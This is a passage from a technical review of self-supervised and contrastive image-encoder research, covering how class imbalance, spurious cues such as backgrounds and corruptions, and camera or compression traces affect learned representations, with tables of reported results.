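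The design favours self-supervised learning. If the random right halves came equally from all ten CIFAR-10 classes, about 12,500 of the common images contained half of an object from a rare class. In that case, rare-class objects were common in the data, and only images with rare-class labels were scarce. The experiment is good evidence that SimCLR learns features that are not needed to predict the labels, but it does not measure how well SimCLR would represent an object that hardly ever appears in the data.

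### How much of the fall comes from a smaller dataset

Liao and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect for ordinary contrastive training on CIFAR-10. They also compared accuracy on the most common fifth of the classes with accuracy on the rarest fifth, or two classes each for CIFAR-10.

| Imbalance ratio | Training images (approximate) | Linear-probe accuracy | Gap between common and rare classes |
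|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 90.93% | 1.54 points |
| 10 | 20,400 | 79.25% | 3.42 points |
| 50 | 14,000 | 75.58% | 3.92 points |
| 100 | 12,400 | 74.24% | 5.69 points |

Accuracy fell by 16.7 points in total. It fell by 11.7 points as the ratio rose from 1 to 10, but the dataset also lost 59% of its images over that range. Another tenfold increase in the ratio lowered accuracy by only 5.0 more points.

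The gap is also small compared with the overall fall in accuracy. If only the rare classes had lost accuracy, the gap would probably be much wider than 5.7 points. It seems more likely that the encoder became worse at recognising most classes, including the most common one, which still had all 5,000 of its images. A smaller dataset could cause this.

On CIFAR-100 too, the gap widened from 2.45 to 7.11 points as the imbalance ratio rose from 10 to 100, while accuracy fell from 51.21% to 47.12%. The gap on ImageNet-LT was 8.47 points.

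Dataset size has a strong effect when datasets are as small as the versions of CIFAR-10, which all have 50,000 images or fewer. In *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?* (2022), Cole, Yang and colleagues trained SimCLR on random subsets of three large image collections. Reducing the training set from a million images to 500,000 typically lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 points, but reducing it from 250,000 to 50,000 often lowered accuracy by more than 10.

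Liao and colleagues did not have a balanced dataset of the same size for comparison, but two other studies did. Hoang, Lee and Kang (2025), in *Unsupervised Contrastive Learning Using Out-Of-Distribution Data for Long-Tailed Dataset*, trained SimCLR on balanced and long-tailed subsets of CIFAR-10 with equal numbers of images. Chang and Chang (2022), in *Offline Clustering Approach to Self-supervised Learning for Class-imbalanced Image Data*, did the same with SimCLR and SimSiam, and also trained both on the full dataset. The next table compares the results at a ratio of 100.

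| Study | Method | All 50,000 images | Balanced, about 12,400 images | Ratio of 100, about 12,400 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | Contrastive learning | 90.93% | – | 74.24% |
| Hoang and colleagues | SimCLR | – | 84.62% | 75.34% |
| Chang and Chang | SimCLR | 73.57% | 69.82% | 62.18% |
| Chang and Chang | SimSiam | 90.40% | 79.23% | 68.54% |
| Liu and colleagues | SimSiam | – | 82.0% | 81.4% |

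The first two rows have similar scores for imbalanced data, so combining them is reasonable. The smaller dataset would then explain about 6 of the 17 points in Liao and colleagues' results, and imbalance about 10. In Chang and Chang's results, dataset size accounts for a third of SimCLR's drop and half of SimSiam's.

In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, nearly all of the loss in accuracy comes from the smaller training set. SimSiam's published accuracy on the whole of CIFAR-10 is 91.2%, so about 9 points of the loss would be due to size and 0.6 to imbalance.

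Each of these estimates has weaknesses. Hoang and colleagues describe training and evaluating their probe on a long-tailed dataset, so part of their 9.3-point difference may come from imbalance in the probe's own labels. Chang and Chang's SimCLR reached only 73.57% on the full dataset, compared with a published 91.1%. They attribute the gap to short training, a slightly different network and a missing augmentation. They also trained for 300 epochs regardless of dataset size, so models trained on the smaller datasets received about a quarter as many updates, which exaggerates the effect of size.

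The two SimSiam results are hard to reconcile. At the same ratio and almost the same dataset size, imbalance lowered the score by 0.6 points in one study and 10.7 in the other. The probes may explain some of the difference. Liu and colleagues trained theirs on 50,000 labelled images, while Chang and Chang used only as many images as they had used to train the encoder. A probe trained on more labels can make better use of a feature that the encoder represents weakly.

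Training length could also contribute. In the theory of Liao and colleagues, frequent features grow faster than rare ones, so stopping early would hurt rare classes most. Nobody has tested either explanation by varying the number of labels or updates in the same experiment.

### Making one class rare at a time

Maity and colleagues (2023) largely avoided the problem of dataset size by cutting only one CIFAR-10 class at a time to 1% of its images. In their representation-harm ratio, a value below 1 means two classes have moved closer together.

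For SimCLR, the ratio for cars and trucks was 0.78 when cars were rare and 0.83 when trucks were rare. The corresponding ratios were 0.85 and 0.95 for deer and horses, and 0.89 and 0.94 for airplanes and ships. The standard deviations over ten training runs were at most 0.012, so even the smallest of these changes is much larger than the variation between runs.

SimSiam, which has no negative pairs, produced similar results in three runs. Its ratios for cars and trucks were 0.83 and 0.88, and it also moved deer closer to horses (0.83) and airplanes closer to ships (0.88). This suggests that the effect does not depend on pushing negatives apart.

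These pairs are similar for different reasons. Cars and trucks share many parts, but Maity and colleagues point out that airplanes and ships tend to appear against blue backgrounds, and deer and horses against green ones. If the encoder relies on the background, this spurious cue could move a rare class's representations towards those of another class. The experiment cannot distinguish this effect from the effect of similarity between the objects themselves.

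Dogs lost the least accuracy when they were rare. Maity and colleagues suggest this is because dogs are arguably unlike the other classes, but that is doubtful, since CIFAR-10 also contains cats, and image classifiers often confuse the two. Cats and dogs may instead be so close in the learned representation after balanced training that making dogs rare does little further harm.

### Separating the encoder from the classifier

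A class that is rare in an encoder's training data is often also rare in the data used to train a classifier on the encoder's representations. Both stages can cause errors. Maity and colleagues measured how much each stage contributes to them using mediation analysis, which divides a total effect among the routes by which it arises.

They trained three linear probes for each rare class. When cars were the rare class, these were

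- a probe trained on balanced labels, using the balanced encoder;
- a probe trained on balanced labels, using the encoder that had seen few cars;
- a probe trained on labels with few cars, using the encoder that had seen few cars.

Write P for the share of cars that a probe calls trucks. The first subscript describes the encoder's training data and the second describes the probe's. The total effect then splits into two parts:

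$$P_{\text{rare,rare}}-P_{\text{bal,bal}}=\underbrace{\big(P_{\text{rare,bal}}-P_{\text{bal,bal}}\big)}_{\text{through the encoder}}+\underbrace{\big(P_{\text{rare,rare}}-P_{\text{rare,bal}}\big)}_{\text{through the probe's labels}}$$

The total effect was 0.798, so the probe misclassified about 80 more of every 100 cars as trucks. Only 0.062 of this effect came through the encoder, and 0.736 came from the shortage of cars among the probe's training labels.

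The second number is so large partly because very few car images were left. Maity and colleagues trained the probes on three quarters of the CIFAR-10 test set, including about 750 images of cars, and cutting these to 1% left seven or eight. A probe trained on so few examples of a class would do badly with almost any encoder.

The division also depends on the order of the steps. The experiment had no probe that combined the balanced encoder with few labelled cars. Suppose such a probe had misclassified 60 more of every 100 cars as trucks. The shortage of labels alone would then contribute 0.60 to the total, and the encoder alone 0.062. The other 0.136 would arise only when both problems occurred together, because a probe with few labels has more trouble when cars and trucks lie close together. The formula attributes this joint part to the probe's labels, so 0.062 may understate how much a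 better encoder would help.

Making a class rare in the encoder's training data lowered accuracy on that class even when the probe was trained on balanced labels. The drop ranged from 7.9 to 15.5 points across the six classes that Maity and colleagues discuss in detail.

Deer lost the most, although deer and horses had moved toward each other less than cars and trucks had. The distance to one similar class therefore doesn't fully predict the total damage. A rare class may also move closer to several other classes, or spread out so that its images are harder to group.

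Some effects were larger with SimSiam than with SimCLR. The share of cars called trucks rose by 0.145 through the encoder, more than twice the increase with SimCLR. For airplanes and ships, the increase was 0.111 with SimSiam and 0.072 with SimCLR. For deer and horses, it was 0.075 with SimSiam and 0.039 with SimCLR.

### Is self-supervised learning robust to imbalance?

Liu and colleagues recommend self-supervised learning because it is more robust to imbalance than supervised learning. Maity and colleagues agree, but object that it still harms rare classes. The comparison between the two methods also relies on average accuracy, which can hide large losses in a few classes.

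For example, if one of ten classes loses 15.5 points and the others do not change, average accuracy falls by 1.55 points, about as much as SimSiam lost in the first CIFAR-10 comparison by Liu and colleagues. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so 100 rare classes could each lose 9 points and lower the average by only 0.9, the amount MoCo v2 lost with 116,000 images. These per-class losses are hypothetical, since Liu and colleagues do not report how the losses were distributed across classes.

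Hoang and colleagues report accuracy for groups of classes, and their CIFAR-100 results show how an average can hide opposite changes. At an imbalance ratio of 100, overall accuracy was only 0.8 points lower than with a balanced dataset of the same size, but accuracy rose by 2.5 points on the most common classes and fell by 3.1 on the middle group and 1.6 on the rarest. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell in all three groups, by 3.0 points on the most common classes and by about 12 on each of the other two.

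The practical value of robustness also depends on how many labels are available to train the classifier. Liu and colleagues trained their probes on every labelled image in a balanced training set. Someone with few images of a rare disease for training the encoder is unlikely to have thousands of labelled ones for training the classifier. The mediation analysis suggests that this shortage of labels could cause most of the errors, even if the encoder is fairly robust to imbalance.

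In *Balancing Representations by Identifying and Generating Under-represented Data*, Laitenberger, Kataoka and colleagues (2026) report averages consistent with Liu and colleagues' findings. They drew two datasets of about 10,000 images each from 100 ImageNet classes, one balanced and the other with a few large classes and many small ones. They trained SimCLR on each dataset and tested the encoders on seven tasks. With a linear probe, the encoders averaged 31.1% and 31.2%, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. Their nearest-neighbour averages also differed by 0.1 points.

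This result does not settle whether imbalance harms rare classes either. Six of the seven tasks use other datasets, and the paper gives no accuracy for individual classes in this comparison. Both encoders were also weak, with only 10,000 training images, which may have left little for imbalance to damage.

The size-matched comparisons from 2025 and 2026 are smaller than the largest one from 2021, which had 116,000 images. *Why Prototypes Collapse* (2025) uses a larger dataset, with about 430,000 images in 8,142 classes and a naturally long-tailed distribution. It examines methods that compare images with learned reference vectors, called prototypes, and says that these methods perform markedly worse on uncurated data. But uncurated data differ from curated data in more than class sizes, and a naturally long-tailed dataset comes without a balanced version of the same size, so the test can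 rank training methods but can't isolate how much imbalance reduces performance.

These experiments do not separate a rare class's small number of images from its small share of the dataset, and the difference matters at larger scales. In the study by Maity and colleagues, 50 cars made up about 0.1% of the images. In a dataset of a billion images, a class with the same share would have a million examples. The random-graph theory depends on the share, so it predicts that the class would still move towards a similar common class. If the harm comes mainly from having too few examples to learn from, it should mostly disappear.

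An experiment could distinguish these explanations by keeping 50 cars in the dataset and adding more and more trucks. If cars are hard to recognise because they make up a small share of the dataset, adding trucks should make them harder to recognise. If the encoder learns useful features of cars from trucks, as the explanation by Liu and colleagues implies, adding trucks should make cars easier to recognise.

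## Experiments that vary a spurious cue

Researchers can also keep class sizes fixed and vary how often a cue accompanies a class, or how easy the cue is to learn. The most controlled experiments use artificial images whose features the experimenter knows. After training an encoder without labels, researchers train one linear probe per feature to see which features it represents.

### Colour, shape and texture

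Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, trained SimCLR on Trifeature, a set of artificial images that each combine one of ten colours, one of ten shapes and one of ten textures. An encoder could use any of the three features to match positive pairs. Colour is the easiest to use, because a probe can predict it accurately even from the outputs of a network with random weights.

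Researchers trained 33 encoders with different settings and compared each encoder's contrastive loss with its probe errors. Encoders with a lower loss tended to represent colour better but shape and texture worse. A lower loss therefore does not guarantee better representations for a particular task.

The temperature τ changed which features the encoders learned. At a high temperature, they represented colour well but shape and texture badly. Lowering the temperature improved their representation of shape and texture but made that of colour worse. Choosing harder negatives, those the encoder already maps close to the anchor, had the same effect as lowering the temperature. Neither adjustment improved all three features together.

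For example, suppose an encoder has so far learned only colour, so it gives the anchor a similarity of 1 with negatives of the same colour and 0 with all others. If the ten colours are equally common, a tenth of the negatives share the anchor's colour. These negatives supply 45% of the total push away from the anchor at τ = 0.5, 94% at τ = 0.2 and almost all of it at τ = 0.05. Colour cannot separate them from the anchor, so the encoder has to learn shape or texture.

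The encoder represents colour less well for a related reason. Assuming evenly distributed features and unlimited negatives, Robinson and colleagues proved that every encoder that minimises the loss ignores any feature that has the same value in an anchor, its partner and all its negatives. Very hard negatives come close to this condition, because most of them share the features that the encoder already uses.

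The same conflict appeared in a second dataset, which combines handwritten digits with photographs of objects. Among seven encoders, those with a lower loss recognized the digits better and the objects worse. Li and colleagues describe the opposite result for similar images, in which the objects suppressed the digits. The layout may explain the difference, because Robinson and colleagues pasted several copies of a digit onto each photograph, so most crops would contain one. If an image has only one digit, many crops miss it, and the background becomes a more reliable way to match crops.

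### How little information it takes

Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, measured how much competing information stops an encoder from learning about a photograph. They created the RandBit data that Xue and colleagues later used. Extra channels in each image hold a random number that is the same at every pixel and in both copies of the image, so cropping and colour distortion do not remove it.

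Probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell quickly with only a few added bits. Fewer than 15 were enough to reduce it to the level expected from an encoder that ignored the photograph completely. Larger batches, MoCo's queue and other contrastive losses did not prevent this. A lower temperature helped slightly, but it worsened the representations when there were no extra bits.

A simple calculation shows why so few bits are enough. In a batch of 512 images, each anchor has 1,022 negatives. The next table gives the average number of negatives that share the anchor's random number, and the approximate loss of an encoder that uses only this number and separates different numbers perfectly.

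| Random bits | Negatives with the anchor's number | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,022 | 6.93 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.50 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 15 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

When the random number has 15 bits, the model can nearly solve the training task with it alone, so learning about the photograph can hardly lower the loss further. Doubling the batch size makes only about one more bit useful. Chen, Luo and Li point out that learning 30 bits would take a batch of more than a billion images.

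Several objects in one image do not always compete in this way. Chen, Luo and Li trained SimCLR on canvases with up to 16 handwritten digits of equal size, placed at random, and tested a probe on single digits. Accuracy was 98.9% after training with one or eight digits per canvas and 96.4% with 16. When the canvas held two digits of different sizes, however, the larger one suppressed the smaller, so the difference in size mattered more than the number of digits.

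### Ordinary training on five benchmarks

Hamidieh and colleagues used five datasets in which, unlike in RandBit, the cue and class usually agree. One is their coloured version of MNIST, where the task is to sort digits into two classes and the cue is the digit's colour. The others are CelebA, MetaShift, Spurious CIFAR-10 and Waterbirds. They trained encoders from random weights on the biased images, then trained a probe on a subset without the correlation.

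| Dataset | SimSiam, average | SimSiam, worst group | SimCLR, average | SimCLR, worst group | Supervised, average | Supervised, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 81.9% | 77.5% | 82.1% | 76.7% | 91.9% | 81.7% |
| Coloured MNIST | 82.1% | 80.7% | 82.5% | 81.7% | 98.4% | 94.9% |
| MetaShift | 55.8% | 42.3% | 55.1% | 45.5% | 89.8% | 83.5% |
| Spurious CIFAR-10 | 75.1% | 43.4% | 69.3% | 36.5% | 89.9% | 79.6% |
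| Waterbirds | 50.7% | 48.3% | 47.5% | 43.8% | 67.9% | 41.1% |

On MetaShift, as on Waterbirds, the self-supervised encoders average close to chance, so their low worst-group scores are weak evidence that they rely on the cue. A supervised encoder reached 89.8% on MetaShift, so the images contain enough information to tell cats from dogs.

The result is clearer on Spurious CIFAR-10, where worst-group accuracy was below average accuracy by 31.7 points for SimSiam and 32.8 points for SimCLR, compared with 10.3 points for the supervised encoder. But the cue may not explain the whole gap. With ten classes, this dataset has more groups than the others, so its worst group is more likely to be a hard class or an unlucky sample. SimSiam's worst-group accuracy also had a standard deviation of 8.9 points.

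On CelebA and coloured MNIST, the self-supervised encoders had smaller gaps than the supervised one. The supervised encoder still did better on the worst group because it was more accurate overall. The self-supervised encoders' main weakness on these two datasets was that they represented the class less well in general.

Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that all five datasets are small for self-supervised training. To separate the effect of the cue in Waterbirds from the effect of the dataset's small size, researchers would need to train an encoder on the same number of images with bird and background independent.

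### Why a balanced probe did not rescue the weak groups

The background doesn't help a probe trained on balanced data, so the probe should learn to use the bird if the representations contain it in a usable form. Hamidieh and colleagues tested this indirectly by repeating their connectivity measurements with SimSiam's representations in place of CLIP's. The table gives the errors of the classifiers trained to tell two groups apart.

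| Dataset | Error when only the class differs | Error when only the cue differs |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 18.9% | 15.7% |
| Coloured MNIST | 37.3% | 3.2% |
| MetaShift | 28.6% | 21.4% |
| Waterbirds | 44.9% | 9.4% |

On Waterbirds with SimSiam's features, the classifier did little better than guessing at distinguishing waterbirds from landbirds on the same background, but it distinguished the backgrounds easily. With CLIP's features, its error was 25.3% for the birds and 11.2% for the backgrounds, so SimSiam's representations were much worse for the birds and slightly better for the backgrounds. The balanced probe therefore had little information about the birds.

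These errors are not estimates of a probe's ordinary error. On coloured MNIST, the classifier was wrong on 37.3% of augmented images, but the probe was wrong on only about 18% of normal test images. Unequal group sizes can also lower the error even when the representations are no better.

A shortage of labels could also have hurt the probe. If its data came from the Waterbirds training set, cutting every group to the size of the smallest would leave 56 images per group, or 224 in total. But when Hamidieh and colleagues repeated the test with encoders trained on ImageNet, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose to 79.3% for SimSiam and 78.8% for SimCLR. On MetaShift it rose to 69.5% and 79.7%. A few labels were therefore enough for a probe on a good encoder. However, ImageNet has far more images, including many of birds, cats and dogs, so this comparison does not measure how much of the original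 failure came from the cue.

On CelebA, balancing the probe's training data probably did help. In *Making Self-supervised Learning Robust to Spurious Correlation via Learning-speed Aware Sampling* (2023), Zhu and colleagues trained both SimCLR and its probe on the biased photographs. The probe classified only 37.2% of the blond men as blond. Yet it would give a random blond man a higher blondness score than a random man with other hair about 95% of the time, so the representations did contain hair colour. The problem was mostly that the probe's threshold was too high for men. With a balanced probe, Hamidieh and colleagues' SimCLR classified at least 76.7% of every group correctly, though their encoder differed in other ways too.

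Another experiment removed the core feature at test time. Hamidieh and colleagues trained SimSiam on Hard ImageNet, a set of 15 ImageNet classes with strong spurious cues, and again used a balanced probe. The probe's accuracy was 79.5% on the original test images and 58.1% when they covered the object with pieces of its surroundings. Guessing would give about 7%. The surroundings therefore carried most of the information the probe needed, even after balancing.

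Few of these experiments measure inter-class similarity directly. The error rates above come closest, but they measure how well a boundary separates two groups, not how far apart the groups are. This makes it hard to compare the effect of a cue with the movement of car representations towards truck representations that Maity and colleagues measured.

### Accuracy as cue and class agree more often

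Zhu and colleagues varied the strength of a spurious cue in corrupted CIFAR-10. They assigned each class its own type of image corruption and applied it to most of the class's images and a random type to the rest. They left out augmentations that resemble the corruptions, such as blurring, so that augmentation would not hide the cue. The test images had random corruptions, and guessing would give 10% accuracy.

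| Agreement between corruption and class | SimCLR | Barlow Twins | SimSiam | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 44.1% | 47.8% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| 98% | 36.6% | 37.7% | 17.7% | 42.4% |
| 99% | 29.7% | 30.4% | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| 99.5% | 23.0% | 22.1% | 13.5% | 30.3% |

Barlow Twins uses no negatives and makes the dimensions of its output vary independently. All four methods lost accuracy as agreement rose, and SimCLR lost almost half.

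Zhu and colleagues conclude that SimSiam is the most vulnerable to the cue and DINO the most robust. However, the table has no scores for data without a correlation, so poor training could also explain SimSiam's result. In Hamidieh and colleagues' tests, SimSiam had a higher worst-group accuracy than SimCLR on three of five datasets.

The probe was also trained on the biased images, so the encoder does not account for all of the drop in accuracy. Park and colleagues measured the probe's contribution in *Self supervised Debiasing Using Low Rank Regularization* (2024). They trained SimCLR on digits with random background colours, then trained one probe on similarly unbiased images and another on images where the colour matched the digit 99.5% of the time. On test images that broke this pattern, accuracy was 96.1% with the unbiased probe and 70.0% with the biased one, so bias in the probe's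 training data alone lowered accuracy by 26 points.

They also trained ordinary supervised networks on corrupted CIFAR-10, which reached 78.7% accuracy without a correlation, 46.2% at 95% agreement and 20.9% at 99.5%. SimCLR's scores were close to these at the same levels of agreement. Training the encoder without labels gave little protection when the probe's labels had the same bias, though the two experiments used different networks.

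Deng and Yang tested the widest range of agreement between background colour and digit, using BiasedMNIST. All the models in the next table were trained with digit labels, so none is self-supervised. The last two columns show results for their proposed contrastive loss, which treats images with the same label as positives. In the last column, training also used labels for the background colour.

| Agreement between colour and digit | Exceptions among 60,000 images | Ordinary network | Contrastive, digit labels | Contrastive, digit and colour labels |
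|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6,000 | 98.2% | 99.0% | 98.9% |
| 95% | 3,000 | 97.3% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| 99% | 600 | 90.8% | 97.2% | 98.1% |
| 99.5% | 300 | 79.5% | 95.8% | 97.5% |
| 99.9% | 60 | 11.8% | 74.0% | 95.0% |
| 99.95% | 30 | 10.1% | – | 92.2% |
| 99.97% | 18 | 10.0% | – | 90.4% |
| 99.99% | 6 | 10.0% | – | 44.7% |

The ordinary network's accuracy fell by only 7.4 points as agreement rose from 90% to 99%, but by 67.7 points as it rose from 99.5% to 99.9%. With both kinds of label, accuracy fell steeply only when the training set had fewer than about 18 exceptions. The same method can therefore look robust or useless depending on which single level of agreement a benchmark uses.

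A self-supervised curve could have a different shape, because a contrastive encoder can use the colour to match copies of an image at any level of agreement.

Even among supervised networks, accuracy can differ widely at the same level of agreement. Park and colleagues also trained networks on digits with coloured backgrounds. At 99% agreement, their networks reached 36.2% accuracy, while Deng and Yang report 90.8%. Differences in the networks and the length of training may explain this gap.

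The experimenters also chose cues that networks learn easily. A background colour or a corruption usually covers much of the image, so most crops contain it. Cues in ordinary photographs may be smaller, less regular or harder to recognise, so these curves cannot be used to predict how strongly an encoder would rely on them.

### Effective rank falls as bias increases

Park and colleagues measured effective rank in networks trained on coloured digits and corrupted CIFAR-10. They paired cue and class either at random or with 95%, 98%, 99% or 99.5% agreement. The rank fell as agreement rose, in both convolutional networks and vision transformers. Accuracy on the digits fell too, from 99.9% with random colours to 88.3%, 68.1%, 36.2% and 13.6% at the four agreement levels. The paper plots the fall in rank as a curve without giving values. Its definition of effective rank leaves out the final exponential,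 so complete collapse gives 0 instead of 1.

The largest singular values stayed about the same or grew, while most of the others shrank. For example, singular values of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 give an effective rank of 4.4. If the first two stay the same and the last three shrink to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, the effective rank falls to 3.2.

These networks learned from class labels, but the evidence for contrastive learning comes from Zhu and colleagues, who compared SimCLR encoders trained on corrupted CIFAR-10 at 95% and 99.5% agreement. Again, the largest singular values were similar, and the rest decayed faster at 99.5%.

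Part of the fall in rank could reflect less variety in the images rather than the loss of the core feature. If colours and digits vary independently, ten colours can add nine directions of variation and ten digits another nine. If each digit always has its own colour, a perfect encoder needs only nine directions for both. Testing every encoder on the same unbiased images would rule out this explanation.

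Park and colleagues provide stronger evidence that rank matters because they intervened on it. They added a term to SimCLR's loss that makes the dimensions of the representation more correlated, which lowers the rank. They trained the encoder on UTKFace, a set of face photographs. The task was to classify gender, and age was the spurious cue, which agreed with the class in about 90% of the training images. Accuracy fell from 36.4% to 26.6% on faces that broke the pattern and from 66.3% to 61.3% on an unbiased mix of faces. If the unbiased score gives equal weight to faces that fit and break the pattern, accuracy on the faces that fit stayed at about 96%, so lowering the rank mainly hurt accuracy on the faces that broke it.

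They also found that SimCLR encoders trained at higher temperatures had lower effective rank and did worse on the exceptions in both UTKFace and CelebA. This fits the Trifeature results, where a high temperature favoured the easiest feature. But harder negatives made little difference on UTKFace, where accuracy on the exceptions stayed between 35.8% and 37.6% over a hundredfold range of hardness, so the trade-off seen in the artificial images may not fully carry over to photographs.

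### Which examples the encoder learns first

Zhu and colleagues also tracked how quickly encoders learned individual images. Their measure of learning speed is the similarity between the representations of an image's two augmented copies during training:

$$s(x)=\exp\!\big(z\cdot z^{+}/\tau\big)$$

Here z and z⁺ are the unit vectors of the two copies. The value rises as the encoder learns to match the copies, and calculating it requires no labels. The researchers used labels only afterwards, to separate the images that fitted the cue from those that did not.

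On corrupted CIFAR-10, with the cue agreeing with the class in 95% of images, SimCLR learned to match the two copies of an image faster when the image fitted the cue than when it was an exception. Zhu and colleagues found the same difference with other two-copy methods and with a masked autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing hidden patches of an image and has no contrastive loss. This agrees with the four-group model's prediction that a dominant cue grows first, though the measure does not identify which feature the encoder uses to match the copies.

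The exceptions are also rare, and that alone could make the model learn them more slowly. If a class has 5,000 images and there are ten types of corruption, about 4,775 images have the usual type and about 25 have each of the others, so the usual combination is about 190 times as common as any single exception. In the theory of Liao and colleagues, frequent features grow faster even when they are no easier to learn.

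Researchers could separate the two explanations by replacing the corruption with a cue that is as hard to learn as the object itself, while keeping agreement at 95%. The exceptions should still lag by the same amount if rarity is the cause, but by less if the encoder relies on the corruption because it is easy to learn.

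## Camera, compression and hospital cues that people do not see

The cues in those experiments, such as a coloured background, are easy to see. Cameras, editing programs and websites also change a photograph's pixels slightly, leaving traces that people rarely notice. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) looked for these traces in 47 released encoders, without retraining them.

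Of the 47 encoders, 24 are versions of the image–text encoders CLIP, OpenCLIP (its open-source counterpart) and SigLIP, which applies a different loss to the same kind of data. Another 11 learned from class labels, and the remaining 12 are self-supervised. The paper describes all 12 as contrastive, but only three, the versions of MoCo v3, use negative pairs. The other nine are versions of DINO and DINOv2.

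### Reading an image's processing history

Ramos and colleagues altered photographs from ImageNet and from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife pictures. They varied one property at a time:

- JPEG compression, with six settings;
- sharpening, with three settings, one of which left the image unchanged;
- size, with three settings (original, half and double);
- interpolation, the formula that calculates new pixels when an image changes size, with four settings.

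They then trained a linear probe on each encoder's representations to predict the processing setting. Each training image had been assigned its setting at random, so what it showed could not help the probe. Any accuracy above chance must come from traces of the processing. Chance is 17% for compression, 33% for sharpening and size, and 25% for interpolation.

On ImageNet, the probe identified compression, sharpening and size with more than 80% accuracy from the representations of some image–text encoders. The compression settings were mild (JPEG quality of 75, 85 or 95 out of 100), so most people would struggle to tell them apart. Interpolation was the hardest property to identify, but accuracy with the best encoders was well above 25%.

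An OpenCLIP encoder built on ConvNeXt, a type of convolutional network, had the highest accuracy. ConvNeXt networks trained on class labels were also highly accurate, so an encoder can pick up these traces without a contrastive loss. The self-supervised encoders were generally the least accurate.

### Reading the camera

Researchers can randomly vary how a photograph is compressed but not which camera took it, so Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr with the camera details stored in each file. No photographer had pictures in both the training and test sets.

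The subject of a photograph can also reveal the camera. For example, people may photograph birds mostly with long lenses. To prevent the probe from using the subject, the researchers hid the central 95% of each image, leaving only a border. Encoders could no longer recognise ImageNet classes from the border.

The probe then had to identify the manufacturer from nine options, where guessing would be right 11% of the time. Its accuracy was above 20% for every image–text encoder and above 30% for some. Some supervised encoders did not reach 20%, and no self-supervised encoder passed 30%. The three groups differed less than they did for processing, and self-supervised encoders gave the best results for some camera settings.

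A second test, on whole photographs, measured how many of an image's nearest neighbours were taken with the same type of camera (smartphone or non-smartphone).

| Encoder | Training | Same camera type, 10 nearest | Same camera type, 50 nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Image–text | 70.0% | 67.6% |
| SigLIP | Image–text | 59.0% | 56.4% |
| MoCo v3 | Self-supervised, with negatives | 58.3% | 54.8% |
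| ConvNeXt | Class labels | 57.1% | 55.2% |
| DINOv2 | Self-supervised, no negatives | 54.1% | 53.0% |
| Vision transformer | Class labels | 53.1% | 52.4% |

If the two types of camera were equally common, guessing would be right about 50% of the time. CLIP's 70% is far higher, but part of that accuracy may come from subjects that people tend to photograph with phones. Accuracy rose when Ramos and colleagues ran the manufacturer test without hiding the centre of each image, so the subject does contain information about the camera.

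They removed this problem by taking their own photographs of 730 objects and scenes. They photographed each one twice from the same angle with automatic settings, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. The task was to match one photograph to its partner among other pictures. The wrong candidates all came from the same type of camera as the partner in one version of the test, and from the same type as the starting photograph in the other.

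The measure was recall@1, the share of searches that rank the partner photograph first. Every encoder had lower recall when the wrong candidates shared the starting photograph's camera type, and image–text encoders had the largest drop. Recall could fall from nearly perfect to below 85%. In the failed searches, the encoder placed the starting photograph closer to a different scene taken with a similar camera than to the same scene taken with a different camera.

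### When the setting agrees or conflicts with the class

Ramos and colleagues also measured how processing affects ordinary classification. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier to predict the subject of each test image and arranged the processing settings of the labelled images in five ways.

| Arrangement | Labelled images of the correct class | Labelled images of other classes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
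| All the same | Same setting as the test image | Same setting | Baseline |
| All different | Different setting | Different setting | Usually slightly below baseline |
| Setting agrees with class | Same setting | Different setting | Above baseline for sensitive encoders |
| Setting conflicts with class | Different setting | Same setting | Below baseline for sensitive encoders |
| Random | Random setting | Random setting | Usually slightly below baseline |

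Compression changed accuracy the most, followed by sharpening and size, while interpolation mostly had little effect. Image–text encoders were the most sensitive and self-supervised encoders the least. Some supervised encoders, mainly those built on ConvNeXt, were also sensitive.

An example shows why the last three arrangements differ so much. Suppose a picture of a dog has a similarity of 0.70 with another dog and 0.65 with a cat, and that sharing a compression setting adds 0.10. If only the other dog shares the setting, the scores are 0.80 and 0.65, so the classifier answers "dog" by a wider margin. If only the cat shares it, the scores are 0.70 and 0.75, and the classifier answers "cat". With random settings, some dogs and some cats share the setting, so the best match from each class gains 0.10 and the classifier still answers "dog".

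A common kind of robustness test can miss the problem for the same reason. It alters every test image but leaves the labelled images unchanged, as in the second arrangement. No labelled image gains from sharing a setting with the test image, so the order of the labelled images stays the same.

The two arrangements that link setting and class are extreme, because the researchers had to build a separate set of labelled images for every test image. A weaker link could easily arise in practice if, for instance, most images of one class came from a single website that compresses them heavily.

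### Why image–text encoders keep more of these traces

Ramos and colleagues attribute the difference to augmentation. Self-supervised training distorts colours and blurs images, which disturbs the fine pixel patterns left by compression and sharpening. CLIP's random crops leave these patterns intact.

To test this explanation, they trained an OpenCLIP encoder on about 15 million image–text pairs, once in the usual way and once with random colour changes, conversion to grey and blurring. They ran this comparison from random weights and from an existing OpenCLIP encoder. In both cases, the extra augmentation greatly reduced the probe's accuracy at identifying processing settings and made classification depend much less on those settings. The effect on identifying cameras was smaller and less consistent.

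This is good evidence that augmentation matters, because the comparison kept the data and the loss the same. But augmentation can't be the whole explanation, because SigLIP was trained without heavy augmentation and still represents JPEG compression less strongly than other image–text encoders.

Weak augmentation also does not explain why an encoder would learn these traces. In SimCLR, a trace that survives augmentation helps to match two copies of the same file. In CLIP, a compression setting helps to match an image to its caption only if the setting is related to the caption's words. This could happen if, for example, online shops and news sites compress and describe pictures differently. Testing this would require control over the training data, which are private for many released encoders.

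### Hospital signatures in tissue images

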